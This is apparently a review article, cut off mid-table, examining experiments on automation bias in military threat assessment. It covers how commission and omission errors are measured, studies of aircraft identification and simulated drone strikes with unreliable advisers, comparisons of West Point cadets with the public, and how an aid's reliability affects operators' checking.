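# Experimental Evidence on Automation Bias in Time-Pressured Military Threat Assessment

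## What automation bias is and how experiments measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid more than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. A decision aid is any system that gives a person an alert, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples are a cockpit warning panel, a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and the software that labels radar tracks for an air-defence crew. Psychologists began running experiments on automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s. Since about 2020, many studies have used an AI model as the aid.

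In military threat assessment the aid sits in the middle of a chain. Radars, satellites and other sensors feed it data, and the software turns the data into a classification: this track is a hostile aircraft, these flashes are missile launches. An operator looks at the classification and at whatever raw data the console shows, judges whether the threat is real, and reports the judgement to someone who can order a response. The operator may have only minutes to do this. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system engaged a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three aircrew died. The operators had gone along with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

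### Following and overriding

An aid can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or override its advice, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct acceptance: the aid labels an enemy bomber hostile and the operator agrees | Rejection of correct advice, which many experiments count as algorithm aversion: the operator lets the bomber through |
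| **Aid is wrong** | Commission error: the aid labels an airliner hostile and the operator agrees | Correct override: the operator recognises the airliner and holds fire |

An aid can also fail by giving no alert. An operator who misses a problem because the aid did not flag it makes an omission error. If the absence of an alert counts as advice that all is well, an omission error is also a case of following wrong advice.

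Jovchevski and colleagues count a commission error as automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence against the advice. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction while the instruments show nothing amiss has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees it and follows the aid anyway. The difference matters for remedies because a clearer display of the raw data should help an operator who did not look, but may do little for one who looked and deferred.

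Strictly defined, algorithm aversion is a habit of discounting an aid's advice, often after seeing it err, even when the aid does better than people. Most experiments record only that a participant rejected correct advice, which is not enough to show aversion, because the participant may have had a sensible reason or misread the case. Whether deferring to a highly reliable aid is an error depends partly on how rare real attacks are.

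The most widely used definition of automation bias, by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, includes a cause. People use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). Experiments mostly observe the resulting errors and have to infer the shortcut. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that even a word like "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests retraining the operator when some omission errors have causes that training does not address.

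### The first experiments with and without an aid

In an early simulator study, published in 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. But attention lapses in any monitoring job, and nobody yet knew whether people with an aid miss more than they would without one. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA designed an experiment to find out and published it in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

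The participants were 80 undergraduates, each working alone. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone or their aircraft symbol passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and assured them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 events, gave no alert on six, and gave a wrong instruction on six.

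| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 events with no alert: missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 wrong instructions: followed | 3.92 (65%) | no aid to follow |
| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row shows the experiment's main comparison. Both groups faced the same six events with the same gauges, but the students with the aid missed about 14 times as many. Commission errors were even more common. Only one student in the aided group made none, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, even though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong.

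The aid still produced a net gain of about five correct responses. It added about 11 on ordinary events but led to about two fewer on events without an alert and four fewer on events with wrong instructions. By the same arithmetic, if people had kept the same habits, the gain would have disappeared once the aid erred on roughly one event in five instead of one in eight.

Excessive faith in the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors well, because the students on average put its accuracy at about 82%. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Students who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. That link rests on a questionnaire that 39 people filled in, so it only suggests a possible cause.

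Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Results like this are a good reason to measure what people do with advice as well as how much they say they trust it.

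Skitka's group also asked whether people follow wrong instructions because they overlook the contrary evidence or because they see it and give it too little weight. In one test, 70 students read about a damaged aircraft whose computer indicated a problem with one engine while the gauges indicated a problem with the other. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. A similar test with 69 students and a car's warning system gave −0.01. As a group, people who could see both sources and their reliabilities mostly followed the better one. Skitka concluded that commission errors arise because people fail to check. The evidence supports this for the simulator task, but a written scenario leaves out the joystick, the moving gauges and the need to look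 for contrary evidence. The results cannot rule out that some operators check and still defer to the computer.

### Judging first or seeing the advice at once

The students with the monitoring aid saw its advice as each event happened, which is an advice-at-once design. The main alternative is the judge-first design, in which participants study a case, record a judgement, see the aid's advice and then give a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the judge-first design to research on how people take advice from one another. This design is now much more common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty had participants judge first and four showed the advice at once, with some using both. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices.

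The judge-first design is useful because it records changes of mind. If a participant starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and ends with the wrong answer, the advice very probably caused the error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) lists the four informative outcomes. A participant who starts right and sees wrong advice can keep their answer or follow the advice, and so can one who starts wrong and sees right advice. Trials where the first judgement matches the advice don't measure reliance, because the participant would probably have given that answer anyway.

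The weakness of judge-first experiments is that everyone has to examine the evidence before the aid gives its advice, and automation bias is supposed to consist of skipping that examination. Such experiments can hardly produce the omission errors that the students in Skitka's study made, and they probably understate the problem for an operator who first learns of a possible attack from the alert itself.

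Experiments that show the advice at once let participants accept it without examining the case themselves. In *Bias in the Loop*, for instance, 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and either accepted or flagged the values that an AI had extracted from them. This design cannot show whether a given participant would have made the same mistake unaided. Testing that requires a comparison group that works on the same cases without the aid, and many studies use a different comparison. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people review an algorithm's scores for job applicants. Half saw scores biased against some of the applicants and half saw unbiased ones. People changed the biased scores more often, so they responded to the errors, but no group scored the applicants without the algorithm.

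A third arrangement has the same people do the task twice, some time apart. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, and two weeks later to estimate it again with an AI's prediction beside each image. This gives every expert a personal baseline without forcing a judgement just before the advice appears. However, pathologists often disagree about such estimates, and an expert might well give a different answer after two weeks even without advice, so some of the changes that look like the AI's influence may be ordinary inconsistency.

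### The same data, several rates of automation bias

No single rate of accepting advice is correct, so researchers define over-reliance by whether the advice was right and, more recently, also by whether the person's own judgment was right (*Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 2026). They must still choose which trials to include in the denominator, and that choice can change the measured rate severalfold.

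Take an invented judge-first experiment with 200 radar tracks, each either hostile or friendly. The aid is right on 160 of them.

| First judgement | Aid's advice | Tracks | Final answer matches the aid | Final answer goes against the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In 12 cases a participant abandoned a right answer for the aid's wrong one. How large is the automation bias?

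| Cases counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 right answers abandoned | all 200 tracks | 6% |
| 12 right answers abandoned | 70 tracks on which the first judgement and the advice differed | 17% |
| 12 right answers abandoned | 36 tracks on which the participant switched | 33% |
| 12 right answers abandoned | 30 tracks on which the participant was right and the aid wrong | 40% |
| 22 final answers that match wrong advice | 40 tracks on which the aid was wrong | 55% |

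Most of these versions appear in published work. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in a way that gives the 17%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the trials on which the person and the aid disagree and the aid is wrong, which gives 40%. An advice-at-once experiment would report 55% if people behaved the same way, because without first judgements it cannot exclude the ten tracks that participants would have got wrong anyway. The switch rate, the share of trials on which a person changes an initial judgement after seeing the advice, also depends on which trials are counted. It is 18% of all tracks, or 51% of those on which the person and the aid disagreed. Algorithm aversion is 10% of the cases in which the aid was right, or 40% of the cases in which the aid was right and the participant had started out wrong.

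Participants in this example raised their accuracy from 75% to 81% with the aid. Some studies report only this before-and-after comparison, which here would show no problem.

The automation bias rate in the pathology experiment depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 cases in which experts overturned a correct judgement after wrong advice. They divided by all 560 aided estimates and reported a rate of 7%, but the same 38 cases make up 57% of the 67 switches. The 7% is also not comparable with the 65% commission error rate of Skitka's students, because Skitka divided by the number of wrong instructions, whereas the 560 estimates include those on which the AI was right. Comparing the two figures therefore provides almost no evidence on whether experts resist bad advice better than students do.

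### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to call a threat

Rates of following advice also combine an operator's sensitivity and response criterion, which psychologists separate with signal detection theory, a method with roots in radar research. Reporting a real threat is a hit, and reporting one that is not there is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the ability to tell threats from harmless events. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the operator needs before reporting a threat. An operator with a high criterion gives fewer false alarms but misses more real threats than one with a low criterion.

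Both quantities follow from the two rates. If z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve below which a share p of cases falls, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the breast-screening figures that von Felten and colleagues use, mammograms detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women. (Medical writers call the 80% "sensitivity", but in signal detection terms it is the hit rate, and sensitivity is d′.) Here d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the criterion, c, is 0.22. If the people reading the images become more willing to flag something, so that hits rise to 90% and false alarms to 20%, d′ is still 2.12 but c drops to −0.22. They catch more cancers because they flag more images, and are no better at recognising cancer.

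A decision aid can change either an operator's readiness to report a threat or their sensitivity. Without any change in the operator's skill, an alert may make them more willing to report a threat, which increases commission errors, and the absence of an alert may make them less willing, which increases omission errors. If the operator instead stops reading the raw data, as Skitka's explanation implies, sensitivity falls, and telling the operator to be more cautious will not restore it.

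## Experiments on telling friend from enemy with an automated adviser

In three recent studies, people classified a target as friend or enemy, saw an adviser's opinion, and could then change their answer. Two studies used pictures of aircraft and one used a simulated drone strike. In all three, the advice was right only about half the time, which the participants did not know. The published rates at which people gave way to the adviser range from 3.9% to 68.9%. Some of that spread comes from the choice of denominator, and much of the rest probably comes from differences in how sure the participants felt of their own answers.

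### The aircraft task

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022 across nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each national sample of 1,000 represented the country's adults, except in Russia and China, where it covered only city residents.

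Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by three features: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten test aircraft, all partly covered. In the five harder rounds, the covering could hide one of the three features completely, so nobody could be certain of the answer.

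In eight of the nine conditions, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants kept or changed their answer. The survey software randomly assigned whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether its opinion was right or wrong, and whether its stated confidence was high or low. Participants read that a high-confidence adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and that a low-confidence adviser was "still undergoing testing". In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

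The well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the untested ones, because the software chose right and wrong opinions at random for both. Participants who took the description into account therefore did not benefit. The experiment shows how people react to advice and to claims about its quality, but not whether those reactions would help them with an aid that is usually right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of about 80,000 trials with an adviser. They switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so this increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

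### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge of a subject to overrate what they know. On this view, people with no background in AI would be wary of it, people with some would be overconfident, and people with a lot would know its limits. To test this, the researchers scored each participant on familiarity (what they had heard or read about AI), experience (programming, and using applications they recognised as AI) and knowledge (two quiz questions), and combined the scores into one index.

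The table gives the model's estimates of how often people switched after advice from an AI, holding other characteristics constant.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures rise and then fall. The rise is better supported than the fall because few participants had high scores. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The simple averages also fall after the peak, so the decline is not just a product of the model. But the model fits a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, and the 16% at the end of the curve is based on very few people.

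A falling switch rate is also weak evidence of good judgement, since someone who ignores all advice never switches. In a more informative analysis, Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in practice and counted the AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake and those that introduced one. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among people with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that the better-informed participants were choosing more sensibly when to follow the AI's advice, although the analysis covers only the less skilled part of the sample.

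How often people switched also depended on their practice scores. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched on just over 25% of trials with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become army officers when they graduate. The director of their compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

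The cadets changed their answers much less often than the matched public, but the paper reports two sets of rates. In its tables, the matched public switched on 23% of trials and the cadets on 14%. In its text and charts, the rates are 11.6% and 6.5%, about half as high, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The tabulated rates are safer to compare with other studies because the tables include the number of trials and the 23% agrees with the full survey.

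The paper's main result concerns commission errors. Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials on which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so the 702 members of the public, with five easy rounds each, should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice, and the cadets about 520. The published totals are close to these numbers, so they almost certainly include trials on which the AI agreed with the participant and trials on which it was right.

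The paper's statistical model uses only trials with wrong advice, so it divides the same errors by about half as many trials and gives error rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. Those trials still include people whose first answer was already wrong, and practice accuracy gives a rough idea of how many.

| Cases counted (easier rounds, AI advice) | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
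| All trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | about 35% | about 11% |

The last row divides the model's figures by the groups' accuracy in the practice rounds, 52% and 77%. People were probably less accurate in the test rounds, which were timed and showed only part of the aircraft, so the true rates could be higher. On all of these measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

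The denominator is a bigger problem for the paper's result on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. But the AI was right on only about half of the trials, so neither figure could have been much above 50% even if nobody had ever switched. The cadets had about 258 trials with correct advice and supposedly rejected it on 229 of them, which would require their first answers to have been wrong on almost 90% of those trials. The 229 must include many trials where the cadet's first answer was already right and there was no advice to reject. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how often either group refused correct advice.

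It also cannot measure omission errors, because every adviser gave an opinion and participants without an adviser had no chance to revise their answer.

### What explains the cadets' advantage

The public's practice scores are a reason for caution in comparing them with the cadets. The practice task had two possible answers, no time limit, and feedback after every aircraft, yet the matched public scored 52%, when guessing would have scored 50%. Many of them had either not grasped the three features or not tried. Someone who is guessing has no contrary evidence to ignore, so following the adviser is not automation bias. The cadets scored 77%, so they more often had a judgment of their own that the adviser could contradict.

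Measured skill explains only a small part of the gap in switch rates between the cadets and the matched public. In the full survey, each additional correct answer in practice went with a switch rate about 1.4 percentage points lower. The cadets averaged 3.9 correct answers out of five and the matched public 2.6, which predicts a gap of around 2 points, but the actual gap was 9. The cadets still switched much less often after the paper's model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. However, five aircraft are a crude test of skill, so adjusting for practice scores removes only part of any real difference in skill.

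The cadets also knew far more about AI. Their average on the background index was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly. They were keener on AI in some ways and warier in others. More of them than of the public called it exciting and saw beneficial uses, but on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public on balance agreed. It is tempting to conclude that education about AI protected them. The paper's own model gives little support for this: neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Only belonging to the West Point group did. (The model tests for a straight-line relationship, so it could miss the rise and fall that the larger survey found.)

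The cadets and the public also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become everyday tools for many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time does not matter, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI background to greater exposure since 2022, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that background changes how people respond to AI advice. The cadets were 72% male and attended a single American academy, while the public group was 43% male and came from nine countries. The cadets' own course director asked them to take part, which may have made them more careful than people in an online panel.

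*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026) attributed the result to the cadets' training. But the researchers trained nobody and had no group of untrained cadets, so they cannot separate the effect of training from the kind of person who enters West Point. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A much better test would be to run the same survey in the same month with civilian students who scored as well in practice.

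### Stated confidence

In the survey of 9,000 people, high stated confidence raised the switch rate by less than 2 percentage points, whether the adviser was human or AI. The switch rate was highest, at about 24%, when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still undergoing testing, participants deferred to the AI more often than to the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a partly trained analyst.

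The description of the algorithm's testing mattered mainly to participants with above-average trust in AI, who switched more often when the algorithm was described as well tested. Those with below-average trust switched at much the same rate whichever description they read. Participants with a perfect practice score also responded to the description, switching on about 20% of trials when the AI was described as well tested and on 16% when it was not. The description made little difference to those with poor scores.

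The cadets responded more strongly than the public to the adviser's stated confidence. By the lower set of rates in Kahn and colleagues' paper, cadets switched on 8.5% of trials with high stated confidence and 4.6% with low. The matched public switched on 11.7% and 11.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper does not directly compare the two groups' responses, but gaps of 3.9 and 0.3 points over thousands of trials probably reflect a real difference between them. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to the cadets.

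The descriptions of the aid in this experiment carried no information, so the cadets changed their behaviour because of an empty assurance. Kahn and colleagues treat this change as a sign that cadets are well calibrated, meaning that their reliance on an aid follows its quality. That would be right if descriptions of military aids were accurate. An officer with the same habit would be helped by an honest description of an aid but more easily misled by an exaggerated one.

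### Random advice from a robot

Far more people deferred to the adviser in the drone experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The first experiment tested 135 students, mostly women, at an American university. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and asked them to treat the simulation as seriously as they could. They explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

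On each of 12 trials, the student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. A tick on a photograph meant that enemies were there, and a tilde (~) meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot, either standing in the room or projected on a screen at the same size, then agreed or disagreed. The student answered again, gave a new confidence rating, heard the robot's reaction, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

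The robot had told the students that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it did not process the images, and it disagreed with the students on half of the trials regardless of the correct answer.

Students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right on 72.1% of all trials, and their final answers were right on 53.8% of the trials where the robot disagreed. If their first answers were as accurate on those trials as on the others, then in every 100 disagreements students switched from right to wrong about 38 times, switched from wrong to right about 20 times, and kept their answer about 42 times. After a disagreement, 61.9% of decisions about the missile went against what the student's first identification implied. The robot's physical presence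 made no difference.

In a second experiment, with 423 American adults online, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, a higher rate than in the first. Their accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than guessing. Holbrook and colleagues used three versions of the adviser: the humanoid on a screen, a box with cameras that talked in the same way, and the same box giving its verdicts only as text. Participants reversed 67.9% and 68.9% of identifications with the two talking versions, and 65.1% with the text-only version.

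Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident in it, although the agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. Some therefore became more confident in wrong answers, an effect that accuracy figures don't measure.

Participants gave way more often when they had first seen an enemy than when they had first seen civilians. The odds of reversing were about 1.6 times as high in both experiments, and for the decision to fire they were more than twice as high. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to talk people into causing harm than out of it. If so, a false all-clear from a threat-warning aid would be more persuasive than a false alarm, at least when the operator has already formed a view and the penalty for a mistaken attack is vivid.

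### Why the robot changed more minds

The 58.3% is higher than the aircraft studies' 23% and 14% partly because it counts only trials on which the robot disagreed with the participant. The aircraft studies count every trial with an adviser, and about half of those advisers agreed with the participant. Counting all the trials in the drone experiments brings the rates much closer together.

| Participants | Changed their answer, as a share of all trials with advice | Accuracy without advice |
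|---|---|---|
| Drone task, students | about 30% | 72% |
| Drone task, online adults | about 35% | 65% |
| Aircraft task, public in nine countries | 23% | 53% (practice) |
| Aircraft task, matched public | 23% | 52% (practice) |
| Aircraft task, West Point cadets | 14% | 77% (practice) |

Skill does not explain the remaining gap in how often people changed their answers. The students in the drone task were nearly as accurate as the cadets but changed their answers about twice as often. Members of the public in the aircraft task were barely better than chance, yet they changed their answers less often than the students.

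The students were unsure of their answers, with an average confidence of 55 out of 100. Those who reversed their answer after a disagreement had started at about 49, and those who kept it had started at 66. Holbrook and colleagues intended this doubt, and used pilot tests to make the task hard enough that people would be unsure but not so hard that they would give up. The aircraft participants could check visible features against a guide, but the drone participants had to recall a symbol they had seen for less than a second, with nothing on the screen to confirm their answer.

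The experiments also differed in feedback. The aircraft participants learned during practice how accurate they were. The drone participants had one practice trial, on which the robot agreed with them, and never learned whether an answer was right. This made it hard to discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred this because the robot disagreed with them half the time. But a participant who believed their own answers were right only 55% of the time would expect a robot that was right 90% of the time to disagree with them on about 46% of trials, which is impossible to tell from 50% over 12 trials. Only someone who knew that their own accuracy was 72% would expect such a robot to disagree much less often, on about a third of trials. The students relied on the robot far more than its accuracy justified, but many of their reversals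 were reasonable given what they could see.

The robot also acted as a partner, explaining the task, staying for all 12 trials, and thanking people for changing their minds, while the aircraft participants met an adviser with a new description in each round. Conversation alone probably adds little persuasive power, since the text-only machine was almost as persuasive, although it too had explained the task aloud at the start. In the second experiment, participants rated the machine's task ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who saw a larger difference deferred to it more.

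The drone participants could take as long as they liked over each decision, while the aircraft participants had to make their first identification within seconds. The drone participants still relied on their aid more, the opposite of what we would expect if time pressure increased reliance. However, the studies differed in too many other ways to support a conclusion about the effect of time.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment with 81 officer cadets. The cadets watched video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops. They controlled a simulated remote weapon and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of an AI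 object detector, and others had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, and the researchers concluded that the cadets trusted their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The labels also only named objects and never recommended shooting, so they put less pressure on the cadets than Holbrook's robot put on the students.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets and that their participants had no relevant expertise. Their result is best read as an estimate of what happens when an operator has weak evidence, no way to check it and no experience of the aid's mistakes. An operator with a clear radar picture faces a situation more like the Australian cadets', while one with a few ambiguous returns faces a situation more like the students'.

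### Serving personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, studied people closer to the real users of such aids than students and cadets are. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting aid already in military use and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less aversion when the aid explained its recommendations.

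In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the automated aid. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

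The result contradicts the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends, and it comes from a far larger military sample than the cadet study. It also fits the reluctance to switch towards killing in Holbrook's experiments. But officers who prefer human sources may still rely too much on both humans and automated aids. If only 60% of targets were genuine, and officers approved 90% of strikes on a human analyst's word and 80% on the aid's, they would show aversion to the aid compared with the analyst, but also automation bias, because they approved more of its strikes than the facts justified. Measuring automation bias requires cases in which the aid is known to be wrong, as in the aircraft and drone experiments, and a military sample as experienced as the Israeli one.

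## How the accuracy of the aid affects acceptance and override

No army would buy an aid as inaccurate as the advisers in the aircraft and drone experiments. Operators know that a fielded aid is right most of the time, so they have good reason to accept most of its advice, but the few cases it gets wrong remain a problem.

### Why a better aid's errors are harder to catch

When an operator handles radio traffic while software labels radar tracks as hostile or friendly, more accurate software gives the operator less experience of what its failures look like. If the software mislabels one track in ten, the chance of 20 correct labels in a row is only 12%, and the operator will soon have a failure to learn from. If it mislabels one in a hundred, the chance is 82%, and more than a third of runs of 100 tracks contain no error.

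Checking also becomes less worthwhile as accuracy rises. Comparing a label with the raw radar data takes a few seconds and helps only when the label is wrong. An operator must check about ten labels to find an error in the poorer software and about a hundred in the better one. Operators with other work to do will therefore check less often. They will then see fewer of the errors, so the software will look better than it is and checking will seem even less worthwhile.

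With invented numbers, and assuming that a check always reveals an error, the effect on 1,000 tracks might look like this.

| Labels that are wrong | Labels the operator checks | Errors the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

Halving the software's errors from 100 to 50 doubles the number the operator misses, because the operator relaxes faster than the software improves. The operator misses about as many errors with the best software as with the worst, but does only a ninth as much checking. Experiments are needed to determine whether real operators relax this fast.

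Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected, so all its failures were misses. Reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied.

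This is good evidence that people stop checking an aid that behaves predictably. It is weaker evidence that they check less as accuracy rises, because the constant group included people whose aid was consistently poor. For the other participants, periods of frequent failure may have kept them checking during the good periods too.

Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version in which watching the systems was the only task. Participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. The neglect seems to occur only when another task competes for attention, as the joystick task did for Skitka's students.

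### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

An aid can give an operator the facts needed for a decision or tell the operator what to decide. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) compared these approaches in a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which 18 participants decided which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. They worked without help and with four kinds of aid, one that only supplied relevant information and three that recommended engagements in different degrees of detail. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

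Participants decided faster with a correct aid than with no aid. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of decisions more with the three recommending aids than with the information aid. At 60% reliability, the kind of aid made no difference to accuracy when the advice was wrong.

A likely explanation is that operators with an information aid still have to look at the evidence and weigh the options themselves. A recommendation lets them skip that step, and they do so when they have some trust in the aid. When the aid is wrong two times in five, they trust it too little for the difference to show. The result is also consistent with the finding that Australian cadets' decisions did not detectably change when labels only named the objects in a video.

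The experiment had 18 participants and tested two levels of reliability, so it can't show how the gap grows at 95% or 99%, where military aids are supposed to operate. It suggests that accuracy alone is a poor measure of how dangerous an aid's errors are. Labeling a radar track "hostile" is closer to making a recommendation than to giving information, since the label states the conclusion the operator is supposed to reach.

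### False alarms and misses

Two aids with the same reliability can make different errors, one mostly missing threats and the other mostly raising false alarms, because an aid has a response criterion just as an operator does. Designers usually set it low and accept more false alarms because a missed danger seems worse.

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert when it sounds, from reliance, which he defined narrowly as not checking the raw data while the aid is silent. False alarms should make people slower to act on alerts, and misses should make them check the raw data more while the aid is silent.

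Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, which happened on half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and the others heard a synthesised voice when their aid detected a failure. The two faulty aids were each right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

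| Aid | What the aid did over 80 trials | Response time to a failure the aid announced | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
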